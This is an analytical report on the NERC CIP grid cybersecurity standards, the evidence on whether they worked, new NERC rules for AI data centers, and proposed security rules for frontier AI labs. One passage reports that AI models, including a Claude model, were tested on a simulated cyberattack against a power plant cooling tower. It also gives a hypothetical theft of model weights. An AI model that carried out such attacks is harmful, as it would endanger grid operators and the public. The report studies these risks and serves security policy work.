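The main reply is that vague rules are harder to audit, and the history of the CIP standards supports this. An early version of the patch rule required companies to assess new patches within 30 days and to document either that they had installed each one or what they had done instead, but it left much else open. Alrich (2018) concedes that the rule led to many disputes between companies and auditors because it was not prescriptive enough. The detailed rule he wants to replace was, at least in part, a response to those disputes.

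Six participants reported that outcome-based standards had made audits longer and more exhausting, since auditors and companies could disagree about what the standard meant as well as what the company had done. These standards also depend more on auditors' judgment, and most participants doubted that all auditors could judge well enough. An auditor who has worked only with office computers may not know that restarting a machine in a power plant can be dangerous. Eight participants thought prescriptive rules were necessary for everyone to understand the requirements the same way.

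FERC saw a similar problem in letting companies declare their own exceptions for equipment that can't meet a requirement. NERC claimed these companies would still have to protect the equipment in some other way. But FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) points out that this duty appeared only in NERC's filings, not in the standards, the glossary or NERC's rules. A company could have honestly believed it had no such duty, and an auditor would have had no text to cite against it.

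Small utilities have a different objection. Fourteen participants thought outcome-based standards are hard for utilities to follow, and seven said small utilities in particular lack the staff and money to design their own solutions. "Small utilities want NERC to tell them exactly what to do", one participant said, while large ones want NERC to leave them alone. Even Alrich's model standard has run into this problem. One drafter said NERC was finding many utilities that had not put a supply chain plan into practice.

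So neither kind of rule suits everyone. *Economic Impacts of Rules- versus Risk-Based Cybersecurity Regulations for Critical Infrastructure Providers* (Massacci, Ruprai and colleagues, 2016) likewise concluded that different approaches may suit different conditions and that simply adding rules could have unintended consequences.

Sahin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the binding rule states the outcome and the detailed steps are optional. A small utility could follow the steps, while a large one could use another method that achieved the same result. This seems better than choosing one kind of rule for everybody, and NIST already does something similar in its guidance for federal agencies. But auditors might treat the optional steps as the real rule because they are easier to check. All four experts who worked with Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line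 checklists, although NIST insists that nobody should use its guidance that way.

The two most burdensome standards, CIP-007 and CIP-010, are changing. Their 2028 versions account for the biggest operational changes in the new set, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). FERC describes the new set as based on objectives, with companies free to choose the approach that suits their systems. NERC's planned "100-series" would go further by letting small utilities keep their detailed instructions while others chose outcome-based rules, but auditors would have to learn to judge both.

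## Evidence on whether the grid became more secure

No published work measures whether the mandatory CIP standards have made intrusions into the grid less frequent or less damaging. The evidence consists mostly of interviews with people who work with the standards, a comparison of the standards with a real attack in Ukraine, and a few known intrusions into US utilities.

### Why there is so little data

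The number of blackouts caused by cyberattacks can't show whether the standards made the grid more secure. No cyberattack had caused a blackout anywhere in North America before the standards took effect, so the number could not fall. None caused one in the standards' first decade either, which could mean that the standards worked or that no capable attacker had yet wanted to cause a blackout.

Intrusions are more common, but utilities rarely make them public. The 16 incident reports that NERC received industry-wide in four years are almost certainly an undercount. Britain has had similar trouble with its NIS Regulations, which require operators of essential services to report serious incidents. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) found 30 cybersecurity incidents in reports obtained through freedom of information requests. The National Cyber Security Centre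 recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in its 2024 reporting year, though that count includes organizations the regulations don't cover.

The British reports may also miss whole kinds of attack, such as espionage, because a spy can copy files without interrupting any service. Every reportable cyberattack on English healthcare in 2024 was ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but espionage made up 36% of attacks in figures from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

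A researcher would also need a group of similar utilities that didn't have to follow the standards. Section 215 binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk electric system, so the United States has no such group. The nearest substitute might be power plants just below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, which resemble those just above it but have to meet far fewer requirements. Even with perfect data, there would probably be too few intrusions to compare.

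Suppose there are 200 plants on each side of the threshold, 1% of the lightly regulated ones suffer a serious intrusion each year, and the stricter rules cut that rate in half. The two groups would then average two intrusions and one intrusion a year. After *t* years the expected gap is *t* intrusions, and if intrusions are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(3*t*). The expected gap reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance when

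*t* = 1.96 × √(3*t*), or *t* ≈ 11.5 years.

Rules that halved the number of intrusions could therefore go more than a decade without showing a clear effect.

Local distribution companies are another possible comparison group, because states regulate their security differently. But Security Magazine's *Study on Electric Grid Resiliency Finds Urgent Need for Cybersecurity Investments* (2019) reports that Vermont Law School researchers, who noted these differences, were still asking for metrics to gauge the industry's progress. Industries with voluntary standards don't provide a baseline either. In 2020, GAO spoke to 12 organizations that used NIST's voluntary framework. All said it had helped them, but the federal agencies responsible for those industries weren't collecting data on improvements.

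Atkins and Lawson came closer to a comparison in *An Improvised Patchwork* (2021), interviewing more than 40 people, including policymakers, about cybersecurity policy in several critical industries. They concluded that policy worked best where firms faced both a serious threat to their operations and pressure from regulators. This gives some support to mandatory rules, but the judgment that policy worked was based on interviews. The grid also faces both the threat and the pressure, so its case can't show which of them mattered.

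### What people in the industry think

Marlene Ladendorff, who had written a cybersecurity plan for a nuclear plant, could find no earlier academic study of whether the standards worked. For her 2014 doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, she interviewed 13 people with experience implementing the early versions. Seven worked for companies subject to the standards, and six were consultants or other outsiders. Recruitment was difficult. An industry trade group helped her find one volunteer, who then withdrew, and others backed out on legal advice or said they "had better not" take part.

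Seven participants thought the standards had made the grid more reliable, four thought they had made it less reliable, one saw no net effect, and one didn't know. Those who saw an improvement cited specific changes, such as firewalls at companies that had none before. The participant who saw no net effect still said companies had made a huge improvement by separating their control networks from their office networks, which had been largely mixed together 10 to 15 years earlier.

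Only two of the four negative answers described harm from the standards. One participant said the best engineers had left their equipment to fill out paperwork, and another said compliance had taken money from reliability and customer service. The other two answers read more like claims that the standards made little difference. One participant considered severe weather a much bigger danger than cyberattacks, and the other's company had already been improving its security because of the growing threat.

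Ladendorff's abstract lists improved reliability among her findings, but the opinions of seven out of 13 participants are thin support for it. She also asked about reliability, not security, and a company could become much harder to break into without any visible change in how often its equipment fails. Only one participant reported an unplanned outage since adopting the standards, and weather had caused it.

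Seven participants also described companies removing or modifying equipment to avoid the standards. Some utilities replaced modern network links, which would have brought equipment under the rules, with older serial cables. Participants saw this as harmful because old equipment lacks newer protections. But a serial link can also be harder for a remote intruder to reach, so the change may have improved or weakened security.

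In *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, an article for Idaho National Laboratory, Ladendorff asked whether there were data to support the assumption that the standards had made the grid more secure, "or only speculation". Her dissertation had collected informed opinions, which are stronger evidence than speculation but weaker than data.

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, a disaster researcher, and Rebecca Slayton, who studies how experts assess technological risks, studied the standards as a way of regulating risks, which companies tend to ignore when the harm is distant in time and falls mostly on other people. According to CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, the Stanford page for the project, they planned to interview and survey engineers, compliance officers and regulators, and people disagreed about whether the standards worked. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*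 (2019), a summary of a talk by Clark-Ginsberg, reports their conclusion that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all, and may sometimes have made them worse. This conclusion is more cautious than the one in Ladendorff's abstract and probably closer to the truth, but neither is based on a count of intrusions.

In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that regulators and industry developed much of the expertise behind the grid standards together, as they wrote and debated the rules. Critics of industry-written rules often worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, partly because only the companies have the necessary expertise. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg say this view wrongly assumes that the expertise exists before the politics begins. Sahin and colleagues credit the joint process with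 helping to bridge the divide between specialists in office computing and specialists in grid machinery, although tensions remain.

If this is right, the standards helped create a profession that can defend the grid, and their benefit goes beyond the controls they require. But most of the people who give evidence on whether the standards work belong to that profession.

More recent assessments are mostly favorable and also rely on judgment. All 22 people in the 2024 interviews valued the standards as a baseline. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a survey of technical standards and research, says CIP's paperwork and regular audits impose a discipline that voluntary standards alone don't. In its roadmap for the standards, NERC (2026) calls them the "backbone" of the grid's mandatory security controls. NERC based the roadmap on ratings of each risk's likelihood and severity and of how well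 existing measures dealt with it, then surveyed the industry to check its priorities.

### The Ukraine attack as a test

On December 23, 2015, hackers remotely switched off substations in Ukraine. *Should the Government Require Companies to Meet Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Infrastructure?*, a Wall Street Journal debate (Forno and Hobson, 2018), reports that 230,000 people lost power for several hours. The attack offers a different kind of evidence because investigators worked out what the intruders did at each stage.

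Ted Gutierrez of SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, compared those stages with the CIP standards as if the victims had been a US control center and substations that had to follow them. He mostly wrote that a control "might" or "may" have helped, but some controls had a much better chance of helping than others.

| What the intruders did | Relevant CIP controls | Would they have stopped it? |
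| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathered information about their targets | Protection of sensitive information (CIP-011) | Probably not |
| Emailed infected Office documents to staff | Training (CIP-004); defenses against malicious code (CIP-007) | Probably not, since office email is mostly outside the standards |
| Used stolen passwords to enter the control network | A controlled entry point with multi-factor authentication (CIP-005) | Probably |
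| Planted destructive software and corrupted devices that relay commands | Monitoring and control of software changes (CIP-007, CIP-010) | Possibly |
| Took over operators' screens and opened circuit breakers | Disabling unneeded remote access (CIP-007) | Probably, if the operators didn't need remote access themselves |
| Reconfigured a backup power supply to cause an outage at a company site | Usually none | No |

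The third step matters most, because the later ones depended on it. The intruders had stolen valid passwords from the companies' office network, so they could log in to the control network as employees. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device, so a stolen password alone would not have been enough. Skilled intruders might still have got in, for example by hiding on an employee's computer until the employee logged in and then taking over the session, but that is harder and gives the company another chance to notice them.

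Gutierrez called the lack of attention to backup power supplies a "glaring gap". Air conditioning and other support systems were also neglected unless they were inside the protected perimeter. He also thought the plans required by CIP-008 and CIP-009 would have helped the companies recognize the attack and recover faster. The intruders had permanently disabled some devices that relayed commands to the substations, so a company with spares could have replaced them sooner.

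This comparison is good evidence that some of the required controls address real attacks, but it favors the standards by assuming that the companies had implemented every control properly and that the intruders wouldn't have changed their plan. Gutierrez also managed SANS's products on the CIP standards and helped write its course on them. He did acknowledge that intruders can still break into systems subject to the standards.

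A bigger problem is that the entire attack took place on the Ukrainian distribution system, and as Gutierrez pointed out, similar US facilities would mostly be outside the CIP standards. The most useful controls also don't apply to low-impact systems, so many small sites on the bulk electric system would not have had to use them either. At a large US control center, though, the standards would probably have made this attack much harder.

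### Intrusions into US utilities

In the best-documented recent US case, the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon broke into the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts that serves two towns. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) reports that the hackers had been in the utility's systems since February 2023 and that the utility noticed them shortly before Thanksgiving that year. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that they stole information on the utility's operational technology.

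Accounts differ on how close the intruders came to controlling the utility's equipment. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade press article, states that they got in through a year-old flaw in a firewall, but that the separation between the utility's networks kept them out of the operational one. Dragos, the security company that helped remove the intruders, found them moving between computers "close to" the operational systems. Its *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025) lists office and operational traffic sharing a network among the utility's earlier problems. Both accounts could be true if the separation was only partial. Intruders can also steal documents about control systems from an office computer.

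None of these accounts gives an impact rating for the utility or mentions whether the CIP standards applied to it. It was almost certainly too small to have any high- or medium-impact systems. As an electricity supplier for two towns, it was mainly a distribution company, so it was probably either not covered by the standards or subject only to the light rules for low-impact systems. Either way, it would have had no 35-day deadline for checking patches. Even a larger utility might not have had to patch that firewall under CIP-007 if the firewall protected only the office network.

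The Littleton intrusion illustrates what can happen where the main CIP standards barely apply, so it is not a failure of those standards. It also doesn't show that utilities with stricter duties do better, because a large utility might have had a similar intrusion and kept it secret. The public knows about this one in such detail because Dragos published a case study to promote its products.

Dragos was already installing its monitoring system when the intrusion came to light. The utility had obtained the system through a government-funded American Public Power Association program, which has awarded more than $14 million to 32 utilities, an average of about $440,000 each. For small utilities, a grant may improve security more than another binding rule, although Dragos is not a neutral judge of the results because the program funded its product.

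A more worrying case for the standards became public in July 2018. According to the Department of Homeland Security, Russian agents had got into control rooms at US electric utilities and could have cut off power. The intruders got past the strictest rules if those control rooms had high- or medium-impact systems, but the case would be more like Littleton if the systems were low impact or belonged to distribution companies. The introduction to Forno and Hobson's debate describes the intrusions but doesn't name the utilities, so it's unclear from this case whether the strict rules failed.

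### Three readings of the evidence

Supporters argue that the standards raised the minimum level of security. This best explains the firewalls, the separated networks, and why critics of the standards still want to keep them. The Ukraine comparison suggests these changes matter, because the intruders there had to cross from an office network to a control network. The main weakness of this argument is that companies might have made many of the same changes anyway as the threat grew. One company in Ladendorff's study was already doing so.

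Critics argue that the standards mainly produce paperwork, and Hobson adds that compliance can give managers a false sense of security. The critics' view best explains where much of the time and money went, and why companies sometimes act against their own security. Ladendorff heard of a compliance team that canceled an exercise because it might reveal a weakness the company would have to report. Another participant knew of companies that couldn't spend $50,000 to upgrade a control system but spent $100,000 to document their compliance. This spending was wasteful, but it doesn't show that the companies would have spent the $100,000 on security without the rules.

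These two readings are compatible, because a company without a firewall gains a lot from a rule requiring one but much less from documenting each year that it still has it. One of Ladendorff's participants said something similar in 2014: the standards had been useful but were probably no longer improving security. That assessment may be out of date, since NERC has added requirements, including the one for monitoring inside protected networks.

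The third reading is that the data can't settle whether the grid became more secure, which best explains why experienced people disagree so much. Heritage Foundation's *Plotting a More Confident Course* asserts that most experts thought the approach was not producing the necessary protection, while Alrich thinks it made the grid much more secure. Both could be right, since an improvement can still fall short of what is needed. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* argues that a rule isn't really based on performance if nobody can measure the outcome, and Mitch and colleagues note that public data don't show which security regimes work best. Lawfare also claims that relying on voluntary approaches has left key systems vulnerable, which is plausible but no easier to measure.

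The third reading is right about the size of the effect and whether it was worth the cost, but it goes too far if it means that nothing is known. The standards probably made large control centers harder to break into than before 2008, because they required basic protections that some companies lacked. There is much less reason to think they did the same for small plants, and almost none for distribution companies.

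NERC could get better evidence by hiring testers to try to break into plants just above and just below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, using copies of the control systems where testing the real ones might cause an outage. If the testers got into 60 of 100 lightly regulated plants but only 40 of 100 strictly regulated ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. NERC could publish the totals without naming any company. The tests would not measure how often real attackers try to break in.

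## Grid rules for AI data centers

The CIP standards bind companies that produce and transmit electricity. In 2026, NERC and FERC began extending grid regulation to some of the largest users of electricity, including AI data centers. NERC calls these facilities computational loads. Section 215 covers users of the bulk electric system as well as its owners and operators, so NERC did not need a new law. Before 2026, however, it had almost always registered companies for the plants and lines they ran, not for the power they bought.

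### How a data center can disturb the grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. An aluminum smelter uses a lot of power, but it can't change its consumption instantly, so grid operators have time to react. The tens of thousands of chips in an AI data center can stop or start together in a fraction of a second. In a proposal to FERC, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that engineers training large models saw power use swing by tens of megawatts when the chips paused together, even in an early and fairly small cluster (IFP, 2026). Some operators run pointless calculations to keep power use steady, which costs tens of millions of dollars a year at the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

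Data centers also disconnect themselves from the grid. Their protective equipment monitors the voltage and may switch the site to backup power when the voltage is abnormal. This protects the computers, but if many sites do it at once, power plants suddenly produce more power than customers use. Frequency and voltage then rise, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

This happened on July 22, 2026 in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, according to Utility Dive. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly and a joint had overheated. Circuit breakers cut off the line within about a twentieth of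 a second. They then tried several times to restore it, as designed, and data centers began switching to backup power during those attempts.

The first wave took 2,970 megawatts of load off the grid. That raised the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts disconnected. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, its largest event of this kind and more than twice the size of similar ones in 2024 and 2025. Dominion's zone lost over a fifth of its load.

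PJM reduced output from power plants and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes. The data centers reconnected within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. But the grid had cleared the fault normally, so the data centers did not need to disconnect. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee.

The lost load was about two and a half times the 1,500 megawatts at which a power plant's control system gets a medium impact rating under CIP-002. The comparison is rough, since losing demand and losing generation push frequency in opposite directions, and the July loss involved many separate sites. Still, data centers can now cause an imbalance as large as those the CIP standards are meant to prevent at power plants.

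The July event was not an attack, but IFP worries that an intruder who took over a data center's load-management software could deliberately cause a similar one by repeatedly starting and stopping enormous jobs to make power use swing. IFP cites no real attack of this kind. Its evidence that one is becoming more likely comes from tests of AI models on a simulated attack against a power plant's cooling tower. In March 2026 the best average result was 1.4 of seven steps, but in May a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. A simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended site, and IFP acknowledges that the result doesn't prove an attack on such a site would succeed. The July event is better evidence for the other half of the argument, that a sudden change in data center load can disturb a regional grid.

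### From an alert to draft standards

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels, covering seven subjects, including how grid companies study, monitor and control computational loads. The alert went to utilities and grid operators already on NERC's register, not to data centers (NERC, 2026). Recipients had to report back to NERC, but according to IFP they did not have to carry out the recommended actions.

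On the same day, NERC published a voluntary guideline that did cover security. It recommends that large electricity users, including hydrogen plants and arc furnaces as well as data centers, separate their networks, control remote access, patch their systems and plan with grid companies for cyber incidents. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC describes the guideline as a bridge while it considers binding rules.

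NERC had already planned to file its first binding standards by the end of the year. On July 16, FERC ordered it to meet that date because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). FERC also ordered a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said that winning the AI race must not threaten reliability (Marshall and Tamborrino, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*, 2026).

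The Virginia event came six days later. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited it in an August letter and asked the heads of companies in the industry to help pass the standards on the first ballot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

On August 19, NERC (2026) revised its plan for registering data centers. The April version had a single category, the "computational load entity". The new version replaces it with a computational load owner, which owns and maintains a site, and a computational load operator, which runs it. NERC also raised the size threshold.

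| | NERC, April | NERC, August | Texas grid operator's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum size | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts | 75 megawatts |
| Minimum voltage | 60 kilovolts | 100 kilovolts | None |
| Type of site | At least 1 megawatt of computing | Mainly computing | Any large load |

*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the figures behind the choice of threshold. NERC expected US data center load to reach about 79,500 megawatts by the end of 2027. A 50-megawatt threshold would cover 86% of that load, while a 75-megawatt threshold would cover 80%. These figures explain why NERC didn't set its threshold as high as Texas did. They don't explain why it dropped the 20-megawatt threshold, a change it made in response to comments on the April version.

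The excluded 14% is about 11,300 megawatts, three times the load that disconnected in July. GAO's criticism of the threshold for power plants applies here too, because small sites can add up to a large loss if they fail together. In Virginia, many sites reacted to the same disturbance within a couple of minutes.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). Walton (2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*) confirms that they kept the 50-megawatt and 100-kilovolt thresholds. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, Brinckman expected FERC to approve it in early 2027.

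NERC therefore filed about four months after FERC's order, compared with seventeen months for CIP-015. It had a head start and took much of the wording from existing standards. It also postponed the hardest question, how large a voltage disturbance a data center must withstand without disconnecting, which it expects to address in 2027. The first standards would not have required the Virginia data centers to stay connected in July.

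### No cybersecurity duties

The duties of data center owners and operators in the August drafts are electrical and administrative:

| Standard | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| CLO-001 | Cooperate with studies before connecting; supply data on how the site behaves electrically and update it at least every 13 months |
| CLO-002 | Supply operating data; stay in contact with grid operators and follow their instructions |
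| CLO-003 | Record electrical disturbances; coordinate the settings of protective equipment |

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes each duty in the drafts, and none concerns cybersecurity. The closest is a requirement to detect when a communication channel with the grid operator has failed, whether from an attack or a broken phone line. Brinckman traces the wording to twelve existing standards, none of them a CIP standard.

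The first phase never included security. *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026) lists the drafting team's six topics, from data sharing to disturbance monitoring. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had suggested covering critical infrastructure protection in a second phase, but IFP reports that the drafting team made no commitment. FERC's July order doesn't mention cybersecurity either. In August, NERC's working group on large loads was referring a proposed security standard to a separate Security Working Group.

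The existing CIP standards won't fill the gap. The package that NERC (2026) put to a vote amended two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid, but it did not add the new owners and operators to any CIP standard, so registering as one brings no CIP duties. A company that also registers as the owner of a power plant or transmission line may have CIP duties for that equipment. The utility that supplies a data center keeps its own CIP duties, but these cover only the utility's systems.

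### Faster connection in return for security

IFP had proposed to close this gap before FERC acted on data center connections in June. Its plan depends on how badly data centers want power. Dominion alone had requests for about 70 gigawatts of new connections in February 2026, nearly three times its record demand. IFP wanted FERC to offer a faster route to data centers that agreed to cut their power use when the grid was short and met binding security conditions, including:

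- separate networks for office computers, AI work and control equipment
- multi-factor authentication and strict limits on remote access
- procedures for patching and for changing the software that manages power use
- prompt notice to the grid company of any cyber incident that could affect power use
- an outside check before the site connects, and further checks later.

This offer might motivate a company more than the typical CIP fine does. A developer with billions of dollars of idle chips would probably pay far more than $10 million to connect a year early. But the incentive is weaker once the site is connected, unless failing a later check has serious consequences.

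The faster route would also not cover data centers that are already connected, including those that dropped off the grid in July, or new ones that take the ordinary route. IFP therefore wanted FERC to order NERC to write CIP standards for all registered computational loads by December 31, 2026, a deadline that would give NERC more time than it had taken to file CIP-014.

IFP argues that such an order would not duplicate the existing CIP standards because, according to NERC's own roadmap, most of the technology that runs the grid is outside the stricter CIP rules. A simpler reason is that the CIP standards don't cover data centers as electricity users at all.

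FERC did not take up either part of the plan. In June it sent separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing a general rule. Energy Central's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Action* (2026) lists the orders' key elements as faster timelines, building data centers next to power plants, and making large customers pay more of the cost of connecting them, but does not list security. The grid operators replied in November with proposals that included a combined one-year review and rules for customers who bring their own power supply (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

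Data center companies would have reason to resist CIP standards. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe's analysis of the April proposal, already warns them about the burden of complying with new NERC standards and the risk of FERC enforcement. A CIP standard that required records for each device, as CIP-010 does, would create a lot of paperwork at a site with tens of thousands of chips. IFP's conditions would avoid most of this because they cover only the systems that could affect the grid.

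### When a tenant's model is stolen

Suppose a frontier lab rents a 300-megawatt data center. One company owns the site and another operates it, and both meet every requirement of the new standards. An intruder steals a lab employee's login and copies the model weights over several days, which barely changes the site's power use.

| Rule | Did anyone break it? |
| --- | --- |
| CLO-001: supply accurate data about the site | No, the site behaves as the data describe |
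| CLO-002: follow grid operators' instructions | No |
| CLO-003: record electrical disturbances | No, there was no disturbance |
| CIP standards | No, none applies to the site |
| IFP's proposed conditions, if FERC had adopted them | Probably not, unless the intruder got in through the systems that control power |

The lab has no duties under these standards, because it neither owns nor operates the site. Even if it owned and operated the site, the answers would be the same. IFP's incident-reporting condition wouldn't help either, since it applies only when an incident could affect power use.

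If the intruder instead ignored the weights and switched the 300 megawatts off and on every few seconds, the model would be safe but the grid would be in danger. Weak defenses would still not violate the new standards, though the operator would violate them if it disobeyed an instruction to stay disconnected. IFP's conditions are aimed at this second case.

Some controls, such as multi-factor authentication, would help in both cases. But IFP's conditions would require them only on systems that could affect the grid, so an inspector could approve the site without checking the servers that hold the weights.

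The size threshold is also a poor guide to where valuable models are. A 60-megawatt cryptocurrency mine with a high-voltage connection would have to register, although it has no AI model to steal. A lab could keep a full copy of its model's weights, which would fit on a few hard drives, at a 10-megawatt site that NERC would never register.

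## Proposals for binding security rules on AI labs

Grid rules do not require frontier labs to protect their model weights. Laws in California, New York and the European Union address the labs' own security, but none specifies how capable an attacker a lab must be able to keep out.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Each developer decides how strong its protections should be, so a developer with a weak framework would comply as long as it followed that framework.

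Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab would therefore probably not have to report an intruder who quietly copied its weights over several days.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach of requiring labs to publish a framework without setting a security level. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

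The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, or risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The requirement is outcome-based, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

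A code of practice, which labs can sign to help show that they comply, adds some detail. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to keep out, including insiders and outside criminals, and adopt the listed measures or equivalents. Whether the goal has to cover foreign governments depends on which attackers a lab should expect.

Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI labs. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These audits may not be very independent, since the developers hire the auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they pick.

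### RAND's five security levels

A law that set a security level for AI labs would need a way to describe it. The usual scale comes from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Rough budget of one attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
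| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Because the scale describes attackers, if attackers improve, a lab can drop a level without changing anything. The upper levels are also hard to verify, since no auditor can mount a billion-dollar attack to test a lab's defenses.

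The earlier report recommends specific measures for each level, but the field has not agreed on how to carry out some of them. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from levels 2 to 4 with existing standards from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. They found no detailed standard for several, including monitoring the software that interacts with the weights and having a team regularly try to steal the weights. A regulator who wanted rules as specific as the grid's 35-day patch cycle would have to develop some of them from scratch.

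### Lessons from eight other regimes

The study by Mitch and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to apply the experience of other industries, including the grid, to AI labs. They reviewed eight US security regimes (seven according to their text, but eight in their overview table) and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few interviewees worked at an AI lab at the time.

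| Regime | Who runs it | A weakness the study describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Department of Homeland Security | Cyber guidance went over a decade without an update |
| High-voltage grid (NERC CIP) | NERC and FERC | Standards did not fully cover NIST's best practices |
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None mentioned |
| Contractors with classified data (NISP) | Department of Defense | Small firms struggle with the cost |
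| Other defense contractors (DFARS) | Department of Defense | Contractors vouched for their own compliance |
| Cloud services for federal agencies (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration | Delays led some agencies to use uncertified services |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services | Investigative staff fell 30% from 2010 to 2023 while breaches rose |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | A council of the card industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws |

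The chemical regime has a further problem, which is that its legal authority expired in 2023 and the government can no longer enforce it.

Mitch and colleagues find three reasons for creating mandatory cybersecurity regimes. The grid and the payment card system depend on many connected companies, so one careless member can harm the rest. Chemical and nuclear plants could cause a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. The other regimes protect sensitive data. The study's proposal for a mandatory AI regime relies mainly on the danger of catastrophe, so its closest models are the chemical and nuclear rules rather than the grid's.

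They conclude that a regime needs four elements:

- a leading body with enough legal authority, expertise and staff
- clear security requirements
- checks on whether companies meet them
- a way to enforce them.

Before 2005, NERC lacked the first and last of these. It had standards but no legal power to enforce them. Health regulators had the power but too few staff. At one point they had only 60 investigators for a regime that covers more than a million organizations. Mitch and colleagues also recommend fitting the burden to each company's risk and resources and involving industry in the design.

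All four elements sound like common sense, but the study doesn't really test them. Every regime it reviewed had all four to some degree, so it had no regime lacking one for comparison. Because public data on security is lacking, the study also often uses "effective" to mean effective at getting companies to comply.

### Why self-attestation fails

The study's best evidence concerns the third element. Under self-attestation, a company declares that it meets the rules and nobody routinely checks. Mitch and colleagues describe two regimes that relied on self-attestation and then checked compliance more closely.

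In the early years of HIPAA, the health regulator relied mainly on organizations' self-assessments and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, with many organizations lacking basic safeguards for electronic records.

The Department of Defense had a similar experience with contractors who handled sensitive but unclassified information. In 2019, audits of a sample of these contractors found missing multi-factor authentication, poor handling of software flaws and weak protection of the information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

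The audits show that a company's own assurances are not enough. They don't show how much outside checks help, because neither case includes a comparable group that had been audited all along. Grid companies find and report most of their recorded violations themselves, but they know an auditor will eventually visit.

### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues turn these lessons into four options, from the strictest to the loosest:

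- **SAFE-AI.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet federal security standards.
- **SecureAI Authorization.** Only developers whose models federal agencies use would have to meet standards. Accredited outside assessors would examine them, and an authorization would last for a set period, such as two years. A developer that fell short could lose its federal work.
- **Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO).** Labs would form a consortium that wrote standards and certified members after an outside audit. Joining would be voluntary, but a member that broke the rules could lose its certificate and have its failure made public.
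- **Collaboration without a compliance regime.** Labs would choose their own security measures, and the government would help with technical standards, intelligence about threats, test attacks and the vetting of staff.

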